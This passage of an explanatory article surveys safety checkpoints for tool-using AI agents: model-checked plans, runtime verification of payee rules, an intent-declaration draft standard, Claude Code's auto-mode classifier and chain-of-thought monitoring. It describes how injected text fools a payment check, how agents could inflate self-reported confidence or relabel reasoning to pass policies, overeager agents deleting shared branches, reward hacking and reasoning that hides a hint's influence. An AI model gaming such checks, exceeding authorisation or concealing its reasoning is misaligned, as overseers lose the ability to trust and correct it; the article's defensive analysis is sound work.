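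Because the plan is written in advance, software can also check it before anything runs. CaMeLoT translates CaMeL's program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to explore every path, much as researchers did with the cruise-control agent. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in this form. The others depended on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

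The checker can also enforce rules about the whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually resolve or escalate any incident ticket it opens. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, most of them designed to break rules of this kind. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

One of the rules requires human approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network. In the checker's logic, the part about isolation is

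**AG**(isolate → approval requested),

where **AG** means "in every state on every path". The formula tests only that the program has requested approval. The researchers' example of a safe plan requests approval and then isolates the computer without checking the answer, so the rule protects anyone only if the approval tool itself stops the program after a refusal.

### What a trace can settle

Other policies can be checked only once there is a trace, because they depend on what the agent found or when it acted. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies by the evidence needed to check them. Runtime verification means checking a system's recorded events against a formal rule.

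| What the policy depends on | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The current call | No payment above $5,000 | The call and its arguments |
| Earlier events | Pay only accounts that the user has dealt with before | A trustworthy record of earlier lookups |
| Time | Export data only within 24 hours of consent | Reliable timestamps |
| Meaning | Do not give unsafe advice | A judgement about the text |

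Two AgentDojo banking runs show why the current call may not be enough. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule can distinguish them by requiring that

□ ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → ◆ known(*p*)).

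In words, whenever the agent transfers money to a payee *p*, that payee must already have appeared in the account data. The sign ◆ means "at some earlier point".

Kekatos and colleagues compared this payee rule with one that required an earlier approval for every transfer. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the approval rule flagged every transfer. On the GPT-4o banking runs, it caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs, while the payee rule caught 70% and flagged 24%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but the payee rule also produced fewer false alarms in a larger set of 700 from many models.

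An attacker who can add text to the record used by the check can fool it. The researchers added a line naming the attacker's account, formatted like a directory entry, to the text available in each of the 403 flagged runs, and the check then accepted the payee in 94% of them. They fixed this by accepting an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. The trick then failed every time, and the detection and false alarm rates did not change. An attacker who controlled the lookup service could still succeed. Anyone who has already sent the user money also counts as known, so an attacker might be able to qualify by making a small payment first.

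Some policies are impossible to test on the existing logs. AgentDojo's logs have no timestamps, and each run contains only one user message, so the user has no chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules about time. They propose that every event record twelve fields, including a timestamp, an approval number, the source of the data, and the state of the system before and after the call. Software could record these fields with little overhead when the agent calls a tool, but the approval number is useful only if the agent stops to ask for approval.

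Better records won't enable the approval rules to judge meaning. The researchers also ran the rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. Most of the unsafe cases involved problems like misinformation, bad advice or leaks of private information, which can occur in an ordinary sequence of calls.

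A checkpoint can use a model's judgment about a tool call without letting the model make the final decision. In MetaPermit, a model answers five set questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the arguments, and a fixed policy turns the answers into a verdict. An auditor can see which answer led to a block. But when Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 cases 20 times, the full set of answers was identical every time in only 6% of cases, and the final verdict in 42%. A model that gave the verdict directly gave the same one every time in 32%. The fixed policy removes some of the variation, but in most cases the same call could still get a different verdict on another attempt.

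### Policies checked before deployment

ActGov also has a model describe each call and a fixed policy decide on it, but it adds a proof about the policy. A language model drafts the policy's rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks that got through. The rules refer only to a fixed set of facts about a call, each with a limited number of possible values. Software computes some of these facts directly, such as whether the task permits the tool. A model determines others, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, by choosing from a list of possible answers.

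Because the number of combinations is finite, an automated solver called Z3 can search all of them for a mistake. For each safety requirement *A*, it looks for facts *r* and a verdict *v* such that

Domain(*r*) ∧ *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*).

This describes a possible situation in which the policy *P* gives a verdict that breaks the requirement. For example, the requirement might be that injected text never causes the agent to send data out. If the solver finds such a situation, the model revises the rules. If it finds none for any requirement, the policy is ready for an administrator to approve. The solver isn't needed while the agent is running, since the checkpoint only applies the finished rules.

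Like the proof about the cruise-control agent, this one doesn't establish that its inputs are true. If the model mislabels an attacker's address as coming from the user, ActGov may allow the email even though the proof is correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models. Without a defence, 3% to 7% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 4% to 11% on AgentDyn. With ActGov, none succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn, but the agents completed somewhat fewer tasks. For example, DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate on AgentDojo when there were no attacks fell from 87.8% to 75.5%.

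The researchers developed these policies on half of each benchmark's attack cases, with human review, and tested them on the other half, which gave the policies an advantage. When they applied the AgentDojo policies to AgentDyn, still no attack succeeded, but the rules also blocked most of the work they had not been written for. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of tasks, compared with 60% under policies made for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no defence. A company would therefore need to develop policies on examples of its own work and probably revise them whenever its tools or tasks changed.

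## A proposed standard for declaring intent before each action

Shavit's audit compares each tool call with a plan made from the user's request and does not use the agent's account of what it is doing. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes using that account as well. Before each action, the agent would state its goal, reasons and confidence. Software would sign and log the statement before deciding whether to allow the action. This would produce a lasting record of declared intent, but the record's value depends on what reviewers can check it against.

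### One author's draft

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire within six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. Sato, of the Japanese company MyAuberge, is the sole author and intends the draft to become a standard, but no IETF working group appears to have adopted it.

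Sato published version 03 on 24 May 2026, version 04 on 10 June and version 05 on 30 June. Version 05 appears to be the latest and expires on 30 December. The versions differ on important points, including what happens when an agent's action doesn't match its declaration. Nobody appears to have published an implementation or a test, so it is unknown how often declarations would expose a bad action or how much they would slow an agent down.

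### From declaration to outcome

The validation checkpoint in this design is called the Governing Enforcement Component. It handles each action as follows:

1. The agent sends a single request containing the name of the action, its credential and its declaration.
2. The component checks the form of the declaration. For example, the declaration must have a new identifier and match the credential. The component rejects any request that has no declaration.
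3. It signs the declaration and writes it to the log with the time of receipt.
4. It applies the operator's policy, written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services.
5. If the policy permits the action, the action runs and the component records it. If not, the component records the denial and tells the agent why.
6. It adds a summary entry that links the declaration to the outcome.
7. If the action ran, it compares the declared action with the executed one and records the result.

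The declaration describes the goal in up to 500 characters and the reasoning in up to 1,000. The agent reports its confidence that the action is appropriate, as a number from 0 to 1, and states whether a person should decide first. It also labels its reasoning as one of six types: applying a rule, drawing an inference, following an instruction, gathering information, moving a mission to its next stage, or retrying after a denial or failure. An agent that retries must explain what has changed.

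The component logs the declaration before it applies the policy, so even a refused request leaves a record of the agent's stated reason. Sato argues that nobody can make up a declaration after the action, since the agent must submit it in the same call that requests the action. That is true if the component works correctly, but a language model may still settle on a payment first and think of a reason while filling in the form.

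### Nine log entries for one payment

Version 04 includes an example in which the policy refuses an agent's payment, a person approves it and the agent then pays. The log contains nine entries:

| | Attempt | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Declaration | Reasoning type "inference"; no person needed |
| 2 | First | Denial | The policy refuses the payment |
| 3 | First | Result | Denied |
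| 4 | Second | Declaration | Reasoning type "retry"; refers to the first attempt and requires a person's decision |
| 5 | Second | Result | Referred to a person |
| 6 | Third | Declaration | Reasoning type "instruction"; cites the person's approval |
| 7 | Third | Action | Payment goes from "pending" to "processed" |
| 8 | Third | Result | Permitted |
| 9 | Third | Comparison | Declared and executed actions match |

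In entry 4, the agent explains that the amount is more than it may pay without approval. Its request for a decision pauses the whole session, so it cannot take other actions in the meantime.

The nine entries do not include the person's approval. A separate draft covers referrals to people, and entry 5 points to the record of the referral. In entry 6, the agent reports the approval in its own words, so an auditor who read only the nine entries would have to rely on the agent's statement that a person had approved the payment.

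Even the number of entries is uncertain. In the example, the component does not apply the policy to the second attempt because the agent has asked for a person. Elsewhere, version 04 requires the component to apply the policy in this situation, which would presumably lead to another refusal and a tenth entry. Two developers who followed version 04 carefully could therefore produce different logs for the same payment. Sato had counted eight entries in version 03, and replaced the example with two shorter ones in version 05.

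### What a match proves

In entry 9, the component compares only the names of the declared and executed actions, character by character. In this example, both names are "ProcessPayment".

Suppose a forged invoice fools the agent. The agent declares that its goal is to pay September's hosting bill, gives the invoice as its reason and reports a confidence of 0.95. It requests "ProcessPayment" and the payment runs. The comparison shows a match, although the money has gone to a fraudster. It would also show a match if the agent knew about the forgery and lied about its goal, because the comparison does not use the goal or the reason.

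The action's name also omits the payee and the amount, and the declaration has no required field for either. The component checks that the declaration refers to the object named in the agent's credential. If that object is a payment record with a fixed payee and amount, the agent can't redirect the money, but that protection comes from the credential, not the comparison. The digest check on Jane's payment was stronger because it covered the whole proposal.

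A mismatch would be more informative than a match, because the two names should always agree if the software is working. Sato lists three possible causes: a programming error, an attacker who takes control of the agent after it submits the declaration, and an agent that exploits the gap between declaration and execution. The comparison can't distinguish between these causes, and it can't stop the payment because it happens after the action.

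In version 04, a mismatch triggers a critical alert and pauses the session until a person responds. Version 05 lowers the alert to a warning. It also introduces a "partial match", for example when an agent declares a wildcard covering every booking action and then confirms one booking. But another rule in version 05 rejects declarations that contain wildcards, so this example should never occur.

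The main limitation, which Sato acknowledges under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", is that a compromised agent may misrepresent its reasoning. Elsewhere, Sato makes stronger claims, such as this one in version 05: "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not." The signature makes it hard to deny that the agent submitted the statement, but other evidence can still show that the statement was false. Only experiments can establish how often a model's stated reasons reflect what drives its actions.

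"Commitment" also means less here than it did for BDI agents. Those agents act on their stored intentions, but in Sato's design the declaration only accompanies the request. The component must pass the reasoning type and confidence to the policy, but need not pass the wording of the goal. An agent could declare that it was booking a flight, request "ProcessPayment", and have the payment permitted and recorded as a match.

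### A confidence score that the agent chooses

One sample policy in version 04 lets an agent close a booking if its declared confidence is at least 0.8, with no other condition.

If the agent were well calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of its decisions were right when it reported 0.8, the threshold would keep wrong closures to a fifth or less on average. But the agent chooses the confidence it reports, and the component does not verify it. An agent that always reported 0.95 would pass every time, giving the rule a false alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%. This could happen without malice if a model routinely reported high confidence or if a forged cancellation request deceived it.

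The feedback in version 05 could make this worse. When the policy refuses an action, the component must tell the agent which fields of its declaration would have to change for the policy to permit the action. Sato's example of this guidance mentions a required confidence of 0.75. An agent refused at 0.7 could gather more evidence until it was more confident, or it could simply write 0.75, and the policy couldn't distinguish the two. Version 05 forbids guidance that reveals the policy's thresholds, but the example appears to reveal one.

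In version 05, Sato adds two safeguards against inflated confidence. Operators must not grant elevated privileges on the basis of declared confidence alone, which would rule out the sample policy if closing a booking counts as an elevated privilege. The component must also issue a warning when an agent's high confidence doesn't fit its results. Sato describes the trigger as more than 40% of an agent's high-confidence declarations ending in a denial or a referral to a person, over a window of at least ten declarations.

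However, the draft defines this percentage in three incompatible ways. Suppose an agent makes ten declarations. Five have a confidence of at least 0.8, and the policy permits all of them. The other five have lower confidence, and the policy refuses three of them.

- By Sato's explanation, none of the five high-confidence declarations ended in a denial or a referral, so the figure is 0%.
- The formal condition divides the number of high-confidence declarations by the number of denials and referrals, which gives 5/3, or 167%.
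- The log entry for the warning divides all denials and referrals by the number of high-confidence declarations, which gives 3/5, or 60%.

The agent's confidence was a good guide to the policy's decisions, but two of the three calculations would trigger the warning.

Correcting the formula would not be enough, because the warning is based on refusals rather than mistakes. If the confidence rule is the only rule for closing bookings, an agent that always reports 0.95 is never refused, so by Sato's explanation its figure stays at 0% and the warning never triggers. To check calibration properly, an operator would have to take a sample of closed bookings, have someone decide which ones the agent should have left open, and compare those decisions with the confidence the agent reported.

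### Where declarations could help

The best argument for declarations is that they preserve what an agent said it intended before it acted. An agent asked about a bad payment a week later may give a new explanation, and its operator may prefer a convenient one. The signed declaration stays the same, so an investigator can check it for contradictions with other evidence.

Suppose a company discovers it has paid September's hosting bill twice. Its accounts would show this without any declaration. But if the agent declared that it was paying September's bill, it may not have noticed the first payment, whereas if it declared that it was paying October's, it may have attached the wrong invoice. Neither explanation is certain, but the investigator can use the declaration to decide where to start. The draft also forbids personal information in declarations, so if the payment had been a refund to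 a customer, the investigator would have to identify her through other records.

Declarations could also let a policy treat an instruction differently from an inference. Jane might be happy for the agent to make a payment she asked for but not one it decided on itself, even though the tool call could be identical. Another sample policy in version 04 permits payments only when the agent labels its reasoning as an instruction. Sato requires the agent to identify the source of the instruction but doesn't require the component to confirm that the instruction exists. If the policy refused a payment because the agent was acting on an inference, the agent could change the label and try again.

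Sato handles repeated denials better. The policy can depend on how many times it has already refused an action, but the component counts the denials from its own log and must not accept a figure from the agent. The agent therefore can't evade a limit of three denials by lying about the count, although the count covers only one action in one session. The component could treat instructions the same way, accepting the label only if it found a signed instruction covering the payment.

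A separate draft on the IETF website proposes an Intent Token, a signed and time-limited statement of what a person authorises an agent to do, which must exist before the agent acts. Sato considers human-signed authorisation compatible with declarations by the agent. Using both would allow the agent's declared intent to be checked against what the person authorised.

Similarly, Version 05 lets the component check and sign a statement of the expected outcome before a session starts, submitted with the credential of the person authorising it. Sato makes this compulsory for the highest of three classes of agent. The component may derive the outcome from a request in ordinary language, much as Shavit's audit derives its graph. If the request goes beyond what the agent may do, the component must report this rather than quietly reduce the goal to something permissible.

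A declaration that nobody can verify may still be a good reason to stop an action. Under Sato's rules, if the agent asks for a person's decision, the action must wait even when the policy would permit it. An agent that asked too often would waste people's time, but one that falsely claimed not to need help could still do only what the other rules allowed. The confidence threshold would be reasonable if it worked the same way, with separate rules deciding which bookings the agent may close and a low score sending the decision to a person.

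### Protecting the log

The value of fixing a statement in time depends on the log being hard to alter. Sato defines three conformance levels, which differ mainly in where the enforcement component runs:

| Level | Where the component runs | Signing key | What an attacker needs to forge or suppress entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Application | In a library or similar code within the agent's software | The application may manage it | Control of the agent's software |
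| 2, Isolated | In a separate process or container | The agent cannot reach it | Control of the component as well |
| 3, Kernel | In protected hardware that can prove what software it is running | Usable only inside that environment | A way to defeat the hardware protection |

Level 1 is the easiest to adopt but the weakest. An agent that can run commands might be able to read the key, change the library or reach the payment function by another route. Level 2 is a better minimum for such an agent, because the operating system keeps the component's memory separate.

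At level 2, the operator still controls the component and can delete an entry without the signatures on the other entries revealing it. Linking entries or sending copies to an outside party can help expose deletions. Version 04 recommends registering session records with an outside service at level 1 and requires it at levels 2 and 3. Version 05 keeps only the level 1 recommendation, which weakens the protection against a dishonest operator.

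Another weakness is an optional field that hides a declaration from ordinary auditors. Sato intends it for operators who handle confidential work. But the agent submits the declaration, so developers would have to prevent the agent from setting this field. Sato also links the three levels to the European Union's AI Act, although complying with a legal logging requirement depends on more than where the software runs.

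### Declarations without reasons

The draft also includes a reduced profile for simple agents that can't describe their reasoning. In version 04, such an agent sends the action's name and the necessary identifiers but leaves out its goal, reasons and confidence. The component then fills in a placeholder goal, marks the reasoning as "unspecified", records a confidence of 0.5 and assumes no person needs to decide. Someone who averaged the logged confidence scores without checking for the reduced profile would include numbers that no agent reported.

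To prevent agents from using the reduced profile to get around policies, Sato requires the component to treat a rule's condition as false if it depends on a missing field. This works for a rule that permits an action when confidence is at least 0.8, because the agent doesn't get permission. But it fails for a rule that forbids an action when confidence is below 0.5, because a false condition means the ban doesn't apply. Sato writes as if the result were always a denial. An operator who uses low confidence as a reason to stop an action should therefore refuse reduced declarations for that action, as the draft allows.

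Reduced declarations go through the same comparison as full ones, because the comparison needs only the action's name. An agent could therefore make a payment without giving any reason, and the log would still record its commitment as verified.

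## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before most changes. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews commands instead of the user. Sato's draft would have an agent explain each action to the checkpoint, but Anthropic designed the classifier so that it never receives the agent's explanations.

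Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a compromise between constant prompts and no checks. Interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Scripted runs still start in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### People approve almost every prompt

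The case for asking a person is that she knows things the transcript doesn't contain, such as what she meant by her request, which work her colleagues still need and which database is live. She can also correct the agent instead of just refusing a command, and she has to deal with the consequences.

Approving commands one at a time protects users only if they read the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex. The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people may reject a plan because they want a different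 design, so the difference may not be due only to how carefully they read.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval becoming a habit. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

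The testers worked in a test environment and had no code or colleagues of their own to protect, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. They also lacked the private knowledge that makes a real user's judgement valuable. Anthropic did not report false-alarm rates for either side, which matter because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users choose their mode and may prefer manual mode for riskier work, so the mode itself may not explain the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm.

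Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. Without the classifier, these users' commands would often run with no review.

### Which actions skip review

*Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which auto mode handles an action:

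1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action and an "ask" rule normally brings up a prompt, whatever the classifier would have decided. A narrow "allow" rule, such as one for running the project's tests, normally lets the action through.
2. It approves most actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory. Some protected paths are exceptions, including Claude's own configuration.
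3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Auto mode suspends "allow" rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because the commands that could do the most damage would otherwise bypass the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from the classifier's checks because the developer can review them through version control. The exemption also avoids delaying every routine edit.

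### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's written instructions for Claude. It does not receive the agent's own messages or the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input because they could lead it to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

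Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It performed worse on actions that exceeded the user's request when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Under the chosen arrangement, the classifier can't always trace where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since restored a little of the missing context. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to the project, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

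### Two stages, then a retry

In the first stage, the model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with an instruction to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first flags the command. The model then reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. The second stage can therefore clear a false alarm but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer method rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Claude Code also blocks the command if it can't read the classifier's reply, so its check fails closed, unlike Gemini CLI's.

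In March, a scripted run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions, because there was no user to ask. According to the later documentation, the agent keeps working, but the blocked action doesn't run. This suits long unattended jobs, but it weakens what Anthropic had described as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

### What "clean up the old branches" permits

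Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up the old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Some branches exist only on her computer, and others are on a server her team shares. The agent finds three local branches whose work is already in the main code, and twelve on the server that nobody has changed for six months. It issues a command to delete the twelve on the server.

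She may have meant only the three local branches, which would be easy to recreate, or all fifteen. "Old" could mean finished or merely untouched, and one of the other twelve might contain a colleague's only copy of some unfinished work. A plan written from her request, as in Shavit's audit, would have the same difficulty.

The classifier receives her sentence and a command that names twelve branches. It doesn't receive the dates the agent looked up, or any message explaining that the branches are abandoned. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The agent chose both the server and the twelve names, and the deletion may be irreversible, so the classifier should block it. Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case, which the company says auto mode would block.

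The agent could now delete the three local branches and ask about the rest. If the developer replies "delete these twelve from the server" and lists them, the same command becomes authorised. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* makes the same distinction for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. A request to clean up the repository doesn't authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules apply even when the user explicitly asks for the action. By default, for example, the classifier should never approve sending private data outside the trusted systems.

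If she replies only "yes, tidy up the rest", the case is difficult again. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a nearby remark as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

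A filter for dangerous-looking content can't make this judgement, because the command is the same in both cases. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested other guardrails on such pairs, changing only the evidence of permission. One content-safety filter let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests. Two other models judged all 160 test cases correctly, so a model can do the task when it is given the policy and the evidence in writing. The branch request is harder because the permission is vague.

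### Error rates in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions in March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

| Test set | Source | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Overeager actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
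| Attempts to send data out | Generated for the test | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. On these figures, the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms it receives and wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions.

The 17% is the most relevant miss rate and the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those that nobody noticed. Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 ordinary calls include ones that skip the classifier. If they do, the false alarm rate among commands the classifier reviews is higher than 0.4%.

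### How many blocks are mistakes

Nobody has published the share of commands that exceed the user's authority, so the table uses three assumed values. Each row is calculated for 10,000 reviewed commands, assuming a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%.

| Share that exceed authority | Correct blocks | False alarms | Missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 68% |
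| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 2% |

Most blocks are mistakes unless at least one command in about 200 exceeds the user's authority. The second stage is still worth using because, in the middle row, it removes about 810 of the roughly 850 false alarms that the first stage alone would produce, while letting through about one more bad command.

False alarms also create less work for people here than at the payment checkpoint, where somebody had to clear each one. In auto mode, the agent usually tries another approach, and the user may never be involved.

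By the same arithmetic, false alarms alone could explain one piece of evidence for the classifier. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included a block. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful without hindering legitimate tasks. But a false alarm rate of 0.4% would produce the same figure if each session had about 26 reviewed commands. Someone would have to check a sample of the blocks to find out how many were right.

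### Why outside tests give different figures

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a miss rate of 81.0%, compared with Anthropic's 17%. They wrote 128 prompts for tasks that involve operating software systems and judged the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Every prompt made the user's aim clear but left something else unclear, such as which targets the request covered or how much damage the action could do. All the test cases were therefore like the branch request, whereas Anthropic's overeager actions came from everyday work.

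The two tests also covered different actions. Of the 253, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Ji and colleagues counted an unauthorised edit as a miss, while Anthropic relies on the developer to find it in version control. Anthropic's approach is reasonable for source code that someone will review before use, but less so for a file that takes effect as soon as it changes.

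Coverage explains only part of the gap, because the classifier's miss rate was still 70.3% on the 160 actions it judged. It blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones (its false alarm rate), so on these prompts a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had given permission.

The two tests also used different definitions of an authorised action. Ji and colleagues compared each action with an answer fixed for the task, while Anthropic used actions that an employee had refused or a review had flagged. If the agent read a vague request too broadly and nobody objected, the action would count as a miss in the first test but would not appear in the second.

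Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and do not claim to contradict Anthropic. Their test dates from April, before some of the later improvements, but it is a good reason not to rely on the 17% figure when requests are vague.

More context can help the classifier catch attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. When Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether its code was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

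The results on prompt injection also vary with the test. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. Repeated runs of one scenario may also tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would have only 72 independent attempts, and the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 4%.

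The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three, three and four out of five runs. Rehberger demonstrated particular attacks on this system, while Trajectory Labs used a fixed set optimised against an older Claude model. His figures show how reliably those attacks worked once he had found them, and he warned that the figures are not a general success rate.

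### Which commands a person should still approve

One response to approval fatigue is to reserve prompts for commands that are hard or impossible to undo. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. With an "ask" rule, a developer can require a prompt for chosen commands and leave the rest to the classifier. Deleting a branch from a shared server is a kind of push, so the sample rule in *Configure auto mode*, which requires approval for every push, should cover the twelve branches. But it would also interrupt every routine push, and a developer who pushes all day might soon approve by habit again. A rule that covers only deletions and force-pushes would be better.

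The study of paid testers suggests that fewer prompts won't be enough. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. They caught just six of the 116 that auto mode missed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second reviewer can also do harm. Jing and colleagues placed another model after their most accurate one and tested the pair on a different set of requests. The second model removed the single wrong approval but rejected 171 legitimate requests. They warn that people may switch the guardrail off if it wrongly refuses too many requests.

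Human review is likely to add more when the approval prompt includes information the classifier lacks. For the twelve branches, the prompt could list each branch's name, who last worked on it and whether its contents exist anywhere else. The developer could then recognise her colleague's unfinished work, which she probably couldn't do from the command alone. She would still be judging one command at a time, so she could miss harm that builds up over steps that each look acceptable.

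## OpenAI's monitoring of what its agents write and do

OpenAI uses models to monitor what its agents do, including the coding agents its own employees use. These monitors read an agent's chain of thought along with its tool calls and try to infer its intent, whereas the classifier in Claude Code never receives the agent's explanations. The value of that inference depends on how much the chain of thought reveals about why the agent acts as it does.

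### The 2025 experiments

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of models that exploited flaws in their training tasks to earn high scores. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, in phrases like "Let's hack", so a monitor that read the reasoning could catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that saw only the actions.

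*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a test by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic that had less encouraging results. Suppose a model answers B to a science question. The researchers ask again and add a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Across six kinds of hint, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hint out to be brief. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

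Both models date from early 2025. Young gave a similar test to 12 models whose parameters are public, and they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. How developers trained a model mattered more than its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reviewer who reads only an agent's closing report would miss much of the evidence. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

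*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A person might reconsider a question after hearing an expert's opinion, find good reasons for the expert's answer, and give only those reasons. This is a fair objection to calling the model's reasoning false, but a monitor looking for the hint's influence would still find no sign of it.

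### Why hard tasks reveal more

Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be useful even when that reasoning is incomplete, because models have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks and tend to do so even when they don't need to.

The second reason comes from the structure of a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, the model passes information through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an earlier one only through the text the model writes and reads back. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers allow therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. Models learn to write from human text, so people can usually understand the chain of thought.

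The hint test shows only what models tend to write, since a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. A plan to sabotage a project over several days and avoid detection would probably need written reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might write down only the harmless part of a plan, and that some dangerous actions need very little reasoning. For example, an agent can delete a database with a single command.

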